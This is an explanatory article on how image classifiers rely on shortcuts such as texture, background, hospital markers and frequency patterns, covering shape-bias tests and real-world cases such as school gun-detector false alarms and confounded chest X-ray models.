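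Each test image combines an object photograph with a texture image through style transfer, which adjusts the pixels of a picture until it meets two conditions inside a trained network. At each location, the network's responses to the picture must resemble its responses to the object photograph. Across the whole picture, the filters that tend to respond together must be the same as for the texture image, regardless of where they respond. The result might have the outlines of a cat and the wrinkled skin of an elephant. Five images for each of the 16 × 16 combinations of shape and texture categories make 1,280, but the analysis left out the 80 whose shape and texture come from the same category, because they contain no conflict.

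Ten people and the networks classified the same mixed images. The people saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patch of visual noise to limit further processing in the brain, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The experimenters told them there was no right or wrong answer.

If *S* is the number of images assigned to the category of the shape, and *T* the number assigned to the category of the texture, then

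shape bias = *S* / (*S* + *T*).

Images assigned to any other category don't count. People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. For a cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50's top three answers were Indian elephant (63.9%), indri (a kind of lemur, 26.4%) and black swan (9.6%). Another group of people, asked to ignore the shapes and click on the texture, still showed a substantial shape bias.

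To find out whether the networks' bias came from their design, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. Texture then no longer indicated the label, while the outlines mostly survived. When the BagNet with 9-pixel windows was retrained and tested on the repainted images, its accuracy dropped from 70.0% to 10.0%, which confirms that little useful local information remained. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images reached a shape bias of 81%, so the same architecture can use either cue, depending on the training images. On ordinary ImageNet, texture is enough to get most answers right.

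### What the score leaves out

Shape bias became the standard way to compare networks with people on this point, but it ignores the images in which a network names neither the shape nor the texture. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that names the shape in 8% of the images and the texture in 2%. Its shape bias is 8 / (8 + 2) = 80%. A network that names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20% has the same shape bias, although the first network names neither correctly in 90% of the images.

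A network's shape-bias score can rise because the network has become better at recognising shapes or because it has become worse at recognising textures. Kim and colleagues found that the score can rise without better shape recognition in quantised networks, whose numbers are rounded to save memory. As they reduced the precision of several ResNets from 32 bits to 2, accuracy on ImageNet fell and shape bias rose. Rounding the weights is very unlikely to have improved shape recognition, and the networks' responses to shape and texture both weakened on a measure that scores the two separately.

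More recent work still uses the score and has the same ambiguity. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained eleven networks with the same architecture and data, varying only how much the training rewarded correct labels and how much it rewarded a good model of what the images look like. Shape bias was closest to the human level at an intermediate mix, so the training objective alone can change the score. But they also cite Wolff and colleagues (2026), who partly reproduced the shape bias of image-modelling networks by filtering the fine detail out of an ordinary classifier's inputs. This filter makes texture harder to use without adding any information about shape.

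Another problem is that many images drop out of the formula. Geirhos and colleagues mention in a footnote that a substantial fraction of their images seemed hard for both people and networks. To measure this, Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the shape in some images and the texture in others. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when everyone gives the same answers and 0 when people agree no more than by chance. Kappa was 0.73 for shapes and only 0.29 for textures. In some images one cue hides the other. For instance, elephant skin hides the shape of a keyboard, and a texture of clocks hides the shape of a bear.

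The measured shape bias also depends heavily on which answers the test permits. The networks learned 1,000 categories, but the test counts only answers from a short list. If a network ranks "rabbit" first, "cat" second and "dog" third, and "rabbit" isn't on the list, the test records "cat". With all 1,000 categories allowed, the convolutional networks that Kim and colleagues tested gave the shape's category for 4% of the cue-conflict images on average and the texture's for 21%. With the short list, the figures were 20% and 30%. Putting these averages into the formula gives a shape bias of 16% with all the categories and 40% with the short list, so texture leads in both cases.

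Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the test images. Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so texture covers more of the picture than the object does. It also carries over colours and pieces of local shape, so a "clock texture" made from a picture full of clocks contains round dials. Burgert and colleagues also note that people in the experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged undecided participants towards shape.

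Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of backgrounds in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* by comparing the original images with versions that had texture only inside the object's outline. Across 86 networks, shape bias was substantially higher on the masked versions. The increase was about as large as the one from training on repainted images, even though the networks themselves were unchanged. Geirhos and colleagues had seen a hint of this in a control experiment, where the networks' texture bias was less pronounced on texture images cut to the outline of an object. The result also fits Hermann and colleagues' finding that networks tend to rely on whichever figure covers more pixels.

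### Taking one cue away

A conflict test measures which cue a network follows when two cues point to different classes. Burgert and colleagues argue that this is different from how much the network depends on a cue in ordinary images, where the cues point to the same class.

A classifier can favour one feature in a conflict test and still classify objects correctly without it. After about 60 training steps, roundness contributed 2.7 to the bouncing classifier's score and elasticity 0.3, so roundness would decide every conflict and the test would show a complete bias towards it. But if we set roundness to zero for every object, the score is +0.3 for elastic objects and −0.3 for the rest. The classifier then gets all 1,000 right, which is better than it does with roundness.

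Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one cue at a time and measured the loss. They chose 50 photographs for each of 16 categories, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, and made four altered versions of each:

- To disrupt global shape, they cut the photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the nine pieces.
- To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6 by 6 grid. This leaves pieces about 37 pixels wide, which are too small to contain most parts whole. (It destroys the global arrangement as well.)
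- To suppress texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. It smooths out fur but leaves strong edges in place.
- To suppress colour, they converted the photograph to greyscale.

Twenty people took part, and none saw more than one version of the same photograph. The timing was the same as in the cue-conflict experiment, but participants chose from an alphabetical list of category names rather than icons, and they could answer "not clear". A network's answer counted as correct only if the network gave the right category a probability above 50%.

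The table gives the accuracy on altered photographs as a percentage of the accuracy on the originals.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (convolutional) | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
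| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| MobileNetV3 (convolutional) | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
| ViT (transformer) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| Swin (transformer) | 92.4 | 71.3 | 90.6 | 94.1 |
| CLIP (transformer trained on captions) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when smoothing removed texture, but only 28% when the small pieces of the image were out of order. If it recognised objects mainly by texture, smoothing should have hurt it most. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, and that the cue-conflict experiment may have picked this up.

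However, the columns aren't strictly comparable, because the shuffle removes more shape than the filter removes texture. Using nearly the same settings on 800 ImageNet photographs, Burgert and colleagues found that the filter left about 52% of the texture, by their measures of fine detail, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. Part of the gap between 80% and 28% must come from this difference. Shuffling also creates artificial straight edges, which could confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape.

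Comparing the rows is safer, since they all use the same altered images. A modern training recipe, with more varied distortions of the training images and a longer schedule, raised ResNet-50's result for local shape from 28% to 62% without a change in architecture. Some of those distortions resemble the shuffle, so this may overstate the improvement. Modern training did not help every network, though, as the rows for EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 show. The transformer labelled ViT did about as well as the modern ResNet-50. CLIP, which learned by matching images to their captions, came closest to people across the four columns combined.

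The pattern also changes with the subject matter. Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 architecture from scratch on medical images and on aerial and satellite images. Removing colour especially harmed performance on most of the medical collections, while suppressing texture harmed the aerial and satellite classifiers much more than those for everyday photographs. In aerial and satellite images, texture may well be a feature that designers want the classifier to use rather than a shortcut, because a field or a residential district seen from above is largely a repeated pattern.

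### Scoring each cue separately

Kim and colleagues built REFINED-BIAS to replace the cue-conflict test. It keeps shape and texture cues separate instead of mixing them. It contains 6,000 images in 20 categories. People recognise ten of the categories mainly by shape (clocks and hourglasses, for example) and the other ten mainly by texture (strawberries and brain coral, for example). The researchers turned photographs into images that show only the shape or only the texture, and people inspected each image.

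A network ranks all 1,000 ImageNet categories for each image. Its shape sensitivity is the average of 1/*r* over the shape images, where *r* is the rank of the right answer. A right answer ranked first counts 1, and one ranked hundredth counts 1/100. Texture sensitivity is the same average over the texture images. A network's texture preference is its texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities. The sensitivities appear alongside this ratio, so the two networks in the earlier example, one with 8% and 2% and the other with 80% and 20%, would no longer look alike.

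On REFINED-BIAS, a ResNet-50 with basic training had a texture preference of 0.49, almost exactly even between texture and shape, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. The two tests also give different results for adversarial training, in which engineers train a network on images with tiny alterations designed to fool it. By the cue-conflict score, adversarial training raises shape bias more than methods that deliberately promote shape. On REFINED-BIAS, it had no significant effect on the preference and did not raise sensitivity to either shape or texture.

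Researchers using the cue-conflict images had also disagreed about whether shape bias goes with higher accuracy. Kim and colleagues reproduced both results. More accurate networks leaned towards texture when the networks compared had the same architecture but different training, and towards shape when they had similar training but different architectures. When sensitivity to shape and to texture was measured separately, the more accurate of the 32 versions of ResNet-50 they compared tended to respond better to both cues.

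However, the figure of 0.49 depends on which categories one picks, because shape and texture come from different categories here. A network that recognises brain coral from its surface and an hourglass from its outline might still go by fur when it classifies a cat. Kim and colleagues also judged their test partly by whether it agreed with their expectations about which training methods should promote shape, and some of those expectations are open to dispute. Still, the test shows that ResNet-50 can use shape when shape is clear, which one would not expect from its score of 22% on the cue-conflict images.

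### The same pieces in a different order

None of these tests isolates global shape very well. An outline has local bends and corners as well as an overall form, so a network could recognise a bear's silhouette from the curve of its ear.

Doshi and colleagues describe a study in which Baker and Elder (2022) tried to separate the effects of global shape and local outline. They cut animal silhouettes in half horizontally, mirrored the bottom half and rejoined the halves. This keeps nearly all of the local outline but gives the animal an impossible body. A classifier that depends on global shape should do worse on these figures, while one that depends on local outlines should hardly be affected. Baker and Elder concluded that networks fail to capture how people perceive an object's configuration. But Doshi and colleagues note that the method has weaknesses. Mirroring half of a symmetrical figure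 changes nothing, and a black silhouette can hide subtler differences in arrangement.

Doshi and colleagues made a stricter test from object anagrams. Each anagram is a pair of pictures made of the same 16 square pieces. In one order the pieces form a wolf, for example, and in another they form an elephant. The team made the pairs with a diffusion model, a program that starts with random noise and removes a little at each step until a picture emerges. At each step, the program calculated one set of changes to make the picture look more like a wolf and another to make the rearranged picture look more like an elephant. It then put the second set back into the original order and combined it with the first. The test has 72 pairs drawn from nine kinds of animal.

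A network's configural shape score is the share of pairs in which it classifies both pictures correctly. A network that ignored the order of the pieces would give the same answer to both pictures, so it would never get both right and would score zero, however well it recognised fur or ears. Guessing at random among nine animals would succeed on 1/9 × 1/9, or about 1.2%, of the pairs. Unlike shape bias, the score doesn't rise when a network is made worse at recognising textures.

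The patterns formed where neighbouring pieces meet are probably not enough for a network to recognise the animal. BagNets, whose windows are large enough to span a seam but too small to cover the whole animal, scored between 1% and 6%.

ResNet-50 scored 16.67%. The most informative comparison is between two transformers with the same architecture, ViT-B/16, and nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet:

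| | ImageNet accuracy | Configural shape score |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 trained on category labels | 76.35% | 23.61% (17 of 72 pairs) |
| ViT-B/16 trained on captions (SigLIP) | 74.96% | 77.78% (56 of 72 pairs) |

With only 72 pairs, a difference of a few points could be chance, but this one is far too large for that. It must come from the training. One network learned to assign labels, and the other to match images with text. Other networks near the top of the list had also learned from captions or, like the DINOv2 family, from images without any labels. The best networks came close to the human score. But the training data differed as well as the training task, so the comparison doesn't show which caused the difference.

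Doshi and colleagues also looked at how the successful networks do it. A vision transformer divides its input into small patches and combines information from them through a mechanism called attention. In a DINOv2 network that scored 61.11%, they restricted attention in one layer at a time. The score fell sharply when each patch could draw only on patches one or two steps away, especially when the restricted layer was in the middle of the network, but it barely changed when each patch could draw only on patches further away. Losing long-range connections affected the ViT-B/16 trained on labels much less, which suggests that it relied on them less.

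A second analysis extends this to networks without attention. It measures how similar a network's internal responses to two pictures are. In ResNet-50, a wolf and an elephant made from the same pieces produced more similar responses than two wolves made from different pieces, all the way to the final layer. The early layers of EVA-CLIP, which also learned from captions, showed the same pattern. Past the middle of the network, the category began to affect the responses, and by the final layers, shared pieces no longer made any difference.

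Training on repainted images greatly increased networks' shape bias but had little or no effect on their configural shape score, which is measured with the anagrams. For a ResNet-50 trained this way, maps of the pixels that influenced its output still highlighted small, detailed fragments rather than the whole object. Across all 86 networks, the two scores had a correlation of 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. The configural score better predicted how robust a network is to noise (a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.62 for shape bias) and how far it relies on the object instead of the background.

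One diffusion model generated all the pictures, and they show only nine animals, so they may not represent every way in which arrangement matters. But a high score is hard to explain unless the classifier relies at least partly on global shape.

### Shortcuts made of waves

A network may also use a cue that people have no everyday word for. Any image is a sum of wave patterns that differ in fineness and direction. The low frequencies make up broad areas of light and dark, and the high frequencies make up fine detail. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues define a frequency shortcut as a set of these waves that a network uses to recognise a particular category.

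To find such sets of frequencies, the researchers used ten ImageNet categories. They removed one frequency at a time from a category's images, ranked the frequencies by how much each removal increased the network's loss, and kept only the top 5%. A person would have trouble recognising many of the resulting images, but networks still recognised container ships and Siamese cats from them. When the researchers kept only those same frequencies in images of other categories, the networks tended to label these as container ships or Siamese cats too, so the frequencies could produce the answer even without the object.

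Depending on the category, the surviving waves corresponded to a texture, a shape or a colour. Wang and colleagues think the network uses whatever separates the categories most easily in the data. For example, stripes give zebra photographs unusually strong middle and high frequencies, while hummingbird photographs are weak at almost all frequencies. A network learned both categories earlier than the others. In all four datasets of artificial images, the first category learned was the one made from a single band of frequencies, even when that band was the highest. Earlier researchers had found that networks that predict numbers start with the broad outlines, but these results count against the idea that networks always do.

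These results separate the question of whether a network goes by shape from the question of whether it goes by the intended feature, which the debate had tended to merge. A rule that labels an image "container ship" whenever a few broad waves are present may count as shape-based, but it is still a shortcut, like the roundness rule.

### Which claims about shape survive

As first reported, convolutional networks trained on ImageNet in the standard way still classify images by texture more often than by shape when the two conflict, even when all 1,000 answers are available. The exact percentages depend on the test as well as the network, since they change with the background and the list of answers.

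The evidence doesn't show that convolutional networks have a built-in preference for texture. The same ResNet-50 architecture behaved differently after training on repainted images, and differently again after a modern training recipe. Nor does the evidence show that these networks depend on texture more than on shape in everyday photographs. Burgert and colleagues make a good case that they depend more on local shape, but their treatments were too unequal to settle which matters more. Local shape and texture are also hard to separate, since the wrinkles in an elephant's skin are a texture but each wrinkle is also an edge.

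The best-supported claim is that many networks make little use of global shape. This is true of BagNets by design, of ResNet-50, and of at least one transformer trained on labels, so switching from convolutions to attention isn't enough to change it. It is not true of the best transformers trained on captions or without labels. CLIP's results in the shuffling experiment are compatible with its using global shape, because a network that can use several cues can do without one of them. People also kept 96.5% of their accuracy when the nine large pieces were shuffled, although they can tell a wolf from an elephant by its shape.

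## What has gone wrong outside the laboratory?

The researchers described in the last section built images in which two cues disagreed. Such conflicts also arise in everyday use, but people tend to hear about them only when a system makes an absurd mistake. Whoever reports the mistake usually also explains it, often by blaming the most striking object in the picture. That explanation is a guess until someone changes the suspected cue and finds that the answer changes too. There is little sign that anyone has done this for the mistakes that made the news, and most of the cases backed by good experiments are less famous.

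### A bald head and a clarinet

In October 2020, the Scottish football club Inverness Caledonian Thistle streamed a home match through an unmanned Pixellot camera. The camera was supposed to follow the light-coloured ball but repeatedly followed a linesman's bald head, so viewers missed some of the play, including the build-up to a goal, according to The Inverness Courier's *Inverness Caley Thistle fans puzzled after unmanned camera followed linesman's head*. The match commentator attributed the error to the shine of the man's head.

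STV News' *Camera confuses linesman's bald head for ball during match* (2020) reports that Pixellot acknowledged a problem with the linesman, but it doesn't mention any test of why the camera followed him. A bald head in sunlight is round and bright, like a ball. A linesman also runs along the pitch roughly level with the play, so his movement might have contributed. Some fans demanded that bald linesmen wear hats or wigs. A hat would have helped separate the two explanations, because it hides the shine without changing how the linesman moves.

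In December 2025, Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, went into lockdown because a gun detector had flagged a student's clarinet. The detector, made by ZeroEyes, scans live video for firearms and was trained on images of more than 100 types of gun. When it flags a possible weapon, company analysts review the footage before anyone alerts the school. Jacobs points out in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that this human check apparently failed too. The principal later asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon, which suggests that the student may have been holding the clarinet like a gun. If so, the detector may have responded to the pose as much as to the instrument.

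The clarinet alarm may not have involved a shortcut. A gun detector is meant to recognize guns by their appearance, so if a clarinet at a certain angle looks like a rifle barrel in a blurry frame, even the intended rule may fail. Similarly, no rule that works from a photograph can tell the bouncing black ball from the identical-looking one that doesn't bounce. The bald head is a better candidate for a shortcut, because a person watching the stream could easily tell it from the ball in the match.

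### The alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of October 20, 2025, a group of students at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, were waiting for a ride home from football practice. A gun detector made by the company Omnilert flagged one of them, 16-year-old Taki Allen. Police officers arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed him and searched him. He had been holding a bag of Doritos, and most headlines attributed the alert to it.

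Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated and disagreed. According to The Baltimore Banner, the inspector general concluded that the software had reacted to "the student's hand movement, including its position and angle", and that the student was holding something near his hip or pocket that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. A company spokesperson said that the lighting on the bag and other features of the image made the bag look like a gun.

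These explanations are compatible, since a crumpled bag may look like a gun only when someone holds it at the hip. One could separate them by running the detector on two edited versions of the footage, one with the bag removed and the hand unchanged, and the other with the bag in place and the hand lowered. No account of the investigation describes such a test, so we still don't know what the software responded to at Kenwood.

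A person also reviewed the picture and didn't catch the error. Omnilert told CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* that the image closely resembled a gun, and that its personnel verified it and forwarded it to the school district within seconds. According to the timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 p.m. and the district's own safety staff had correctly cancelled it by 7:06. CBS News instead places the cancellation after the search. In the district's timeline, the principal, who had not noticed the cancellation, reported the alert at 7:17 to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23. The inspector general noted that anyone who opened the alert on a phone and zoomed in on the hand could easily miss the text message cancelling it.

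Allen is Black, and his family believes that racial bias played a part. WMAR-2 News reports that the inspector general found no evidence of this. According to The Baltimore Banner, one reason is that the software ignores race and gender and looks only at moving objects. But a program that never receives a person's race can still make more mistakes about one group than another, for instance because dark skin and a dark object are harder to tell apart in poor light. Settling the question would require comparing false-alarm rates between groups.

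Kelleher reports in *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun* that four current and former students sued Omnilert, the county, its police department and its public schools on November 17, 2026. They allege unreasonable search and seizure, false arrest, false imprisonment and negligence, and they want the court to bar the schools from using Omnilert until training and protocols improve. Their lawyer said the case was about people who let AI replace their own judgement. The defendants did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

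### Why a good detector still gives mostly false alarms

The inspector general found that Omnilert has sent Baltimore County's staff thousands of alerts since 2023, and that fewer than 1% of them required a call to the police. Guns in schools are so rare that even an excellent detector could produce the same figure, so it doesn't prove that this one is bad.

The district's system monitors 9,500 cameras. The other numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the system checks 1,000 scenes per camera on each of 180 school days, or 1.71 billion scenes a year. Suppose also that ten of those scenes show a real gun, and that the system detects 99% of guns and raises a false alarm on only one harmless scene in a million. It would then produce an average of 9.9 correct alerts and about 1,710 false ones a year. Only about 0.6% of its alerts would be correct, despite the low false alarm rate.

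In general, if *p* is the share of scenes that contain a gun, *h* the share of guns that the detector catches, and *f* the share of harmless scenes that it flags, then

share of alerts that are correct = *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is tiny, the result depends almost entirely on how *f* compares with *p*. Catching every gun would add a tenth of a correct alert per year. For half of the alerts to be correct, the detector could flag no more than about one harmless scene in 170 million. Its makers can get closer to that rate by requiring stronger evidence before it sends an alert, but then it will miss more guns.

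So the share of false alarms is weak evidence of which feature a detector uses. A shortcut would change which harmless scenes set the detector off. A detector that reacted to a bent hand at hip height would keep flagging people who stand that way, and it might miss a gun that someone held differently. Finding such a pattern would require records of false alarms and misses, and companies publish little of either. In Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, said that the algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint but that nobody yet knows how well they work in the real world.

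A classifier can also fail because the object never appears on camera, whatever cues it has learned. In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed a 16-year-old classmate while an Omnilert gun detection system was running. The company says that he did not brandish the gun within view of the cameras running its detector. If so, the detector had no image of the gun to classify.

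### Animals in unfamiliar places

Researchers get better evidence about which cues a classifier uses when they control the images. The best-known studies of this kind date from 2018 to 2020, and their figures describe networks from those years, not current ones.

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) opens with photographs of cows. A commercial labelling service gave the label "cow" a confidence of 0.99 for an animal in a pasture, but for cows by the sea, its top five labels included "beach" and "water" and not "cow". A few pictures can only illustrate the problem, so the researchers studied it using images from camera traps, which biologists leave in the wild to photograph animals when triggered by heat or motion. A camera trap stays in one place, so its background hardly changes, and a classifier can easily learn to associate particular animals with particular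 backgrounds.

Beery and colleagues used a dataset of 57,868 images from 20 sites in the American Southwest, each labelled as one of 15 kinds of animal or as empty. They trained a network on pictures taken at ten of the sites on even-numbered days, then tested it on pictures from the same sites on odd-numbered days and on pictures from nine other sites. The network misclassified 19.06% of the animal pictures from the familiar sites and 41.04% of those from the new ones, even though the species and region were the same and the overall mix of animals was similar.

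The researchers then trained and tested a network on images cropped to a tight rectangle around each animal, which removed most of the background. The error rates fell to 8.14% at familiar sites and 19.56% at new ones. Cropping shrank the gap from 22 percentage points to 11, but the error rate at new sites was still more than twice the rate at familiar ones, which suggests that the scenery was not the network's only problem.

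The experiment shows that the network depended on something specific to the sites. Scenery is probably part of it, as even a rectangle around a coyote contains some desert, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of scenery from those of lighting, camera angle and the type of flash (infrared or white), which also differ between sites. More pictures of the same places would not have solved the problem. Using all the training images from each site instead of a quarter of them raised accuracy at new sites by less than three points.

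Researchers still use these pictures. *WildIng* (2026) pairs them with camera-trap images from the African savanna to study how a change of region affects a wildlife classifier.

### Swapped backgrounds

A more direct test keeps the object and replaces only the background. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, did this with ImageNet photographs grouped into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle. They cut out the objects and pasted each one onto a background from another photograph. In one set of images, the new background came from the same class, so a dog might stand where another dog had stood. In another, it came from a randomly chosen class.

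The difference in accuracy between images with same-class backgrounds and images with random ones measures how much a network relied on the background's class. Comparing random backgrounds with the original photographs would have exaggerated this reliance, because cutting and pasting also lowers accuracy. A ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet scored 96.2% on the originals, 82.3% with same-class backgrounds and 76.3% with random ones, so only the last six points of the drop came from the background no longer matching the object's class. Across the ImageNet networks the researchers tested, the difference ranged from 6 to 14 points. For networks trained only on the nine broad classes, it ranged from 13 to 22 points, and the researchers could not fully explain why these did worse.

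Xiao and colleagues also trained networks on images with the objects removed. These networks classified about 40 to 50% of the images correctly, compared with 11% by chance, so the backgrounds carry information about the class.

Their most quoted figure, that backgrounds can fool a network on 87.5% of images, comes from a search for the worst case. For that share of objects, at least one of the many available backgrounds made the network name the background's class instead of the object's. An ordinary swap is far less harmful, as the differences above show. But some backgrounds fooled the network on many objects. The most effective insect background made a ResNet-50 answer "insect" for 52% of the objects that were not insects.

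Networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet were better at classifying backgrounds alone, yet they lost less accuracy when the background was misleading. This fits the finding from the shuffled and smoothed photographs that a network can use a cue without depending on it.

*How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) still uses the method, placing cut-out objects on plain black, plain white or noisy backgrounds to measure how much a network can recognise from the object alone.

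### The hospital in the X-ray

A misleading background, such as a beach behind a cow, is easy to see, but the misleading feature in a medical image may be one that no doctor would think to look for.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. They had 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a group of hospitals in Indiana. They measured each network's performance by its AUC, which is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

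A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals combined, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The network may have relied partly on recognizing which hospital an X-ray came from. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and only 1.2% of those from NIH, so knowing the hospital helps a great deal in ranking patients from the two together. It doesn't help rank patients within one hospital, and the network did worse on each hospital separately, with an AUC of 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH.

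About 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from NIH. A rule using only the hospital could therefore give every Mount Sinai X-ray a high score and every NIH X-ray a low one. If we draw one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, the rule ranks them correctly when the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH, which happens about 73% of the time. About 25% of the time, both come from the same hospital and their scores tie, which counts as half a correct ranking. The rule's AUC is therefore about 0.73 + 0.25/2, or 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule on the actual test set.

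The researchers trained a separate network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for 99.95% of those from NIH and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. Technicians place small metal tokens on the patient to mark left and right, and these differed between hospitals. Most other regions of the image also indicated the hospital. This experiment shows only that the hospital was available as a cue, and the pneumonia network might have ignored it.

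Zech and colleagues varied how well a patient's hospital predicted pneumonia. They drew five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. In every set, 5% of the patients overall had pneumonia, and only the division of those cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and at NIH | AUC on new X-rays from these two hospitals | AUC on X-rays from Indiana |
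|---|---|---|
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital did not help predict the disease, the network did equally well everywhere. As the hospital became more predictive, the network scored higher on the familiar test but not on the Indiana X-rays. Since the lungs were no easier to read in one training set than in another, the improvement must have come from recognising the hospital. The shortcut may also have made the network worse at reading lungs. The Indiana scores are lower in the unbalanced rows, but only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so the margins of error are wide.

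The problem also occurs within a single hospital. Another network could tell Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays from those taken on its wards without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%). The researchers later found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that one of them stored its images with the colours inverted.

Treatment can also leave a cue. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, and the drain is much easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse. A classifier that learned to detect drains would find patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and could miss those who still needed treatment.

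### Marks on the film

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, few hospitals had collected X-rays of patients with the disease. Many researchers took their positive examples from one source and their negative examples from another, so every difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. This corresponds to removing all 50 conflict cases from the bouncing example.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this approach. Their positive examples were 408 X-rays that others had gathered from scientific publications and websites, and the negative ones came from the NIH collection of 112,120. The networks did very well on test X-rays similar to those they were trained on, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain. The researchers checked some other explanations for the drop.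 Simpler models did no better, and the drop remained when the researchers counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist saw signs of COVID-19 in their X-rays.

DeGrave and colleagues then tested a specific cue, the markers that show which side of the body is which. The style of these markers differed between the sources. The researchers swapped the markers between one positive and one negative X-ray. For the negative X-ray, the swap raised the network's output, the log odds of COVID-19, by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. For the positive X-ray, it lowered the log odds by 5.63, which divides the odds by about 280.

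Pasting in any patch might change a network's score, so the researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Judging by their p-values, none of these lowered the positive X-ray's score as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative X-ray's score more. Shoulders tended to be at the very top of the COVID-19 images, and moving the shoulders in a negative X-ray up to the top edge also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, by a factor of about 700. These figures come from individual images, so they show that the cues can change an answer but not how often this happens.

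Zech and colleagues recommended testing on data from a variety of hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues accept that this is necessary but show that it isn't enough, because some shortcuts also work at new hospitals. If men are more likely than women to test positive at both the old hospital and the new one, a network that recognises a patient's sex from an X-ray will keep part of its performance at the new hospital without detecting any disease. The researchers found that networks could recognise sex at new hospitals as well as at familiar ones.

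They also trained networks on a second dataset, with positive and negative X-rays from the same region of Spain. They expected fewer shortcuts, but performance again fell by a large amount at other hospitals. The positive images came from several hospitals and the negative ones from a single hospital, and the two sets were taken in different years.

Later work suggests that careful data collection helps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes programs that each test for one shortcut. In COVIDx, a collection assembled by computer scientists, the programs showed that sharpness and contrast predicted the label. They detected neither cue in three collections curated by medical professionals, although those collections could still contain other shortcuts. A systematic review one year into the pandemic found few radiology models fit for clinical use, and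 *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason.

### Medical cases from 2026

Doctors choose some cancer treatments based on biomarkers, measurable properties of a tumour such as a particular mutation. Detecting them usually requires a molecular test. Several groups have instead trained classifiers to predict biomarkers from ordinary microscope images of the tissue, which would be faster and cheaper than molecular testing.

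*Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (2026), a study led by Muhammad Dawood, examined classifiers that predict biomarkers from tissue images, using samples from more than 8,000 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. Biomarkers often occur together, so a classifier can appear to detect one by picking up visible signs of another. Accuracy often fell when these correlations were absent, according to Oncology News' *Are AI pathology tools seeing real biology — or hidden bias?* Fayyaz Minhas, one of the researchers, compared the classifiers to someone who judges a restaurant by the queue outside, as quoted in The ASCO Post's *Research suggests AI pathology models may take unreliable shortcuts*.

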